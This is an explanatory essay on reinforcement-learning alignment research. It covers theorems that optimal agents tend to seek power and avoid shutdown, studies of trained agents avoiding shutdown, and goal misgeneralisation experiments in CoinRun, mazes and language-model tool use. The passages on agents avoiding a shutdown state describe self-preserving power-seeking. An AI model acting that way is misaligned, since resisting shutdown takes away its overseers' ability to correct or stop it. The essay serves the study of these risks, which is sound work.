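- For any discount factor, an action is optimal for most rewards if the courses open to the agent afterwards include a copy of those open after the alternative, with the same timing but different states. This condition is hard to satisfy. Even the two doors fail it, because the junction delays the agent by one step.
- If the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, only the states or loops where it ends up matter. For most rewards, it does best to end up in the larger of two sets, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.

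The second version implies that, for most rewards, an agent that can stay in at least three different states will avoid ending up in any particular one of them. Turner and colleagues apply this to *Pac-Man*, using an example where moving left leads straight to death and a single "game over" state, while the other moves keep thousands of endings within reach. Most rewards for these endings have nothing to do with the game's score, but most still favour staying alive. The same argument applies to shutdown if the designers represent it as a state the agent cannot leave.

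Turner and colleagues call the ability to achieve many goals *power*, and measure it by how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over rewards. Empowerment, by contrast, ignores what the outcomes are worth. With uniformly distributed rewards and the agent's present reward left out, X has a power of 1/2 and the junction has 2/3, or 9/10 if it leads to nine end states. Optimal behaviour does not always favour the more powerful state, and Turner and colleagues also give an environment in which going there is a detour for most rewards.

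### Do the results apply to trained agents?

One objection is that designers don't draw an agent's reward at random. A designer who wants the agent at X will put the reward there, and the agent will go left, no matter how many end states lie behind the other door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and that some permutations are more likely than others in practice, but they reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem does not prove it, because it is a claim about how designers work.

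Another objection is that the theorem describes optimal policies, which an agent in training may never find. If the junction lay at the far end of the corridor where every left move leads back to the start, an agent exploring at random might settle for X under almost any reward.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) answers this by dropping the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. In one example, a procedure that optimises nothing is given a number from 1 to 6 and picks outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the procedure from A to B, and it picks B for five of the six numbers. The result does not apply to a procedure that always picks A, because that procedure cannot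 be redirected. The same is true of an agent that never finds the junction, whatever its reward. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the result covers a given training method.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a new situation in which it can avoid being shut down. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The doors show why this is plausible. If X, Y and Z never occurred in training, the training rewards do not constrain how the agent values them. If every ordering of the three is equally likely, the chance of going right is 2/3 again. But a real learner may strongly favour some of the goals that fit its training, and counting those goals would then predict its behaviour poorly.

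Philosophers have examined how much such results can predict. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that no measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face. If each choice leads to a different pair of end states, for instance, counting gives no reason to expect one over the other. The paper argues that predictions are more reliable when an agent can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. In the example, this would be like the right turn leading to X as well as Y and Z. Without discounting, going right would then be at least as good as going left for every reward, so there would be no need to count.

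Thorstad (2026) is more critical. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he concludes that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish a strong enough claim to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. The doors example shows one gap, since keeping Y and Z available takes nothing away from anyone else. Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. Their theorem does show that a transition graph can favour one behaviour under most assignments of reward, but how often this matters depends on which rewards designers choose and what agents learn from them.

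### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies what agents learn when a single reward fits several goals. It uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and in every level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

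The experimenters then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

The reward function was correct, since it rewarded agents only for getting the coin. But in the training levels, an agent that ran to the right would earn the same reward as one that looked for the coin, so the two goals were indistinguishable in training. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it far less often in the test, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. The reward and the learning algorithm were the same, so the change in the levels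 caused the improvement.

An agent can also run into a coin by accident, so the experimenters measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than they would have if it were invisible, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents were trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20 per cent of the level. They learned to collect coins placed anywhere in the level, even though they had never seen one near the start during training. Unlike in the original experiment, running to the wall during training did not always lead to the coin.

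Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

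In the cheese maze, agents kept using location as a guide even when the cheese's position varied within a small region near the corner. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

In the task with keys and chests, only opening a chest gives a reward, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting keys is therefore useful but unrewarded, like fetching the key in the ten-cell maze. In training, chests were plentiful, so nearly every key was useful. In the test, half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

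### Whether the agent has a goal at all

An agent that misses a coin may be failing rather than pursuing a different goal, and Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the difference. In a grid of 20 by 20 cells, they calculated how likely a path was to be produced by an agent heading for some cell, and by a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that imitated an agent lost outside its memorised route. They generated these paths with a program, so the result shows that the measure can separate the two cases, but not that it works for trained networks.

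A trained agent may not have one consistent goal either. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value of each state. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to states next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. The experimenters then made the wall permeable. An actor seeking the states the critic valued most would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, both of which fitted the training levels perfectly.

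### How often the levels distinguish the goals

Agents can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the right one. Suppose the highest possible return is 1 and the coin is at the end in 99 per cent of levels. A policy that always runs to the end loses nothing in those levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return could therefore produce this policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The theorem shows that misgeneralisation is possible when levels that distinguish the goals are rare, but not that it will happen.

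They tested this in three grid-world tasks, varying the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from an alternative. In the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests tasks, agents with ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10 per cent. In the third task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the agent could learn to go to the dish instead. There, about 1 per cent was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, so no single share seems to be safe for every task.

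Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the training levels by *regret*, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. In the example, running to the end has an average regret of at most 0.01, but its regret in a level with a moved coin can reach 1. A program that picks levels with high regret will therefore keep presenting those levels until the agent learns to go for the coin. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its return on any mixture of the available levels is within that same margin of the best return.

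The method depends on how well the program can estimate regret. When the researchers used a graph algorithm to compute the exact best return for each level, their most flexible method worked at every positive share of goal-distinguishing levels they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Without the algorithm, the program had to use the highest return the agent had achieved in each level. This version did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. Chests are scarce in the levels that distinguish the goals, so agents rarely get a high return there by chance, and the program underestimates the regret. If no level distinguishes the goals, the program must also be able to create one.

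All these methods assume that the reward is also correct in the rare levels. Within each task, the experimenters changed only which levels the agent trained on and kept the reward function and the PPO learner the same.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

When training never distinguishes two goals, which one the agent learns depends on what it can see and how it learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Their agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, apparently because colour is easier to learn than shape.

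Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and found a more complicated explanation. In the original maze, the program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents with different random seeds to reach a yellow line. Most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

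Their explanation is that the agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will go for a green line, while one that used the red channel will go for the yellow gem. Both channels work equally well in training. The agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly when choosing between a red and a green line. Their preference between these two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else also played a part.

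These agents all had the same reward, type of maze and learning algorithm. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so an experiment with a few agents can easily miss such cases.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared more combinations of shape and colour. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object in small mazes, then tested them with pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, similar to a chess rating, predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90 per cent of clear-cut comparisons that were not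 used to calculate the scores.

Here shape usually mattered more than colour, which Brown and Young attribute to a known tendency of image-processing networks. But the preference varied with the particular features: an agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. Black was the colour with the weakest influence, and the maze walls were also black. Painting the walls red would test whether black's weak influence comes from the maze or the network.

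### What the agent learned before

Brown and Young also trained agents on one object and then another. The agents often still valued features of the first object when those features no longer brought a reward. Earlier training could also prevent new preferences from forming. Agents trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses, although the reward in the final stage was the same.

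Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2, and all features start at 0 and change equally fast. Training only on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red and diamond each have a value of 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to each of its features. The final values are 1.5 for red, 1 for diamond and 0.5 for cross. The agent will go for a red cross when no other object is present, but it will prefer a red diamond when both are present.

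The full model, which lets features differ in strength and affect one another, correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in about 88 per cent of clear cases across 298 agents. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right in 77 per cent, and one that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87 per cent. What an agent has trained on therefore matters a good deal, usually much more than the order. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so their individual examples are less reliable than the averages.

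Language models have already had extensive training before reinforcement learning begins. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, for which a web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code was useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In some runs, every factual question came with an irrelevant tag that looked like a label from a web index. Later adding this tag to simple mathematics problems raised these agents' search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 per cent, compared with a rise of only 1.4 percentage points in agents trained without the tag.

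The agents still tried to answer the question, so their mistake was about means rather than goals. But the cause is similar, because in training the tag always appeared with questions where searching helped. The reward also gave the agents little reason to avoid unnecessary searches. They answered 83.0 per cent of the simple problems correctly with the tag and 84.4 per cent without it.

The same regularity did not always have this effect. When the mathematics problems carried tags that suggested code, the agents did not learn to run much unnecessary Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues note that the agents had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at the mathematics, and conclude that an agent has to learn to use a tool well before it can associate an irrelevant cue with that tool. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because it comes from one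 task that the agents learned well and one that they did not.

The meaning of the tag also mattered. When the factual questions carried tags that suggested code, these tags raised the rate of searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. They accompanied the factual questions as regularly as the earlier tags had, so the agents must have been using what the language model had already learned about the words.

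When Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the tag made almost no difference to how often the agents searched. This fix requires a judge that can tell when a search is needed. A designer could also try adding the tag to some of the mathematics problems in training. This would break the regularity without changing the reward, much as moving a few of the coins did in CoinRun.
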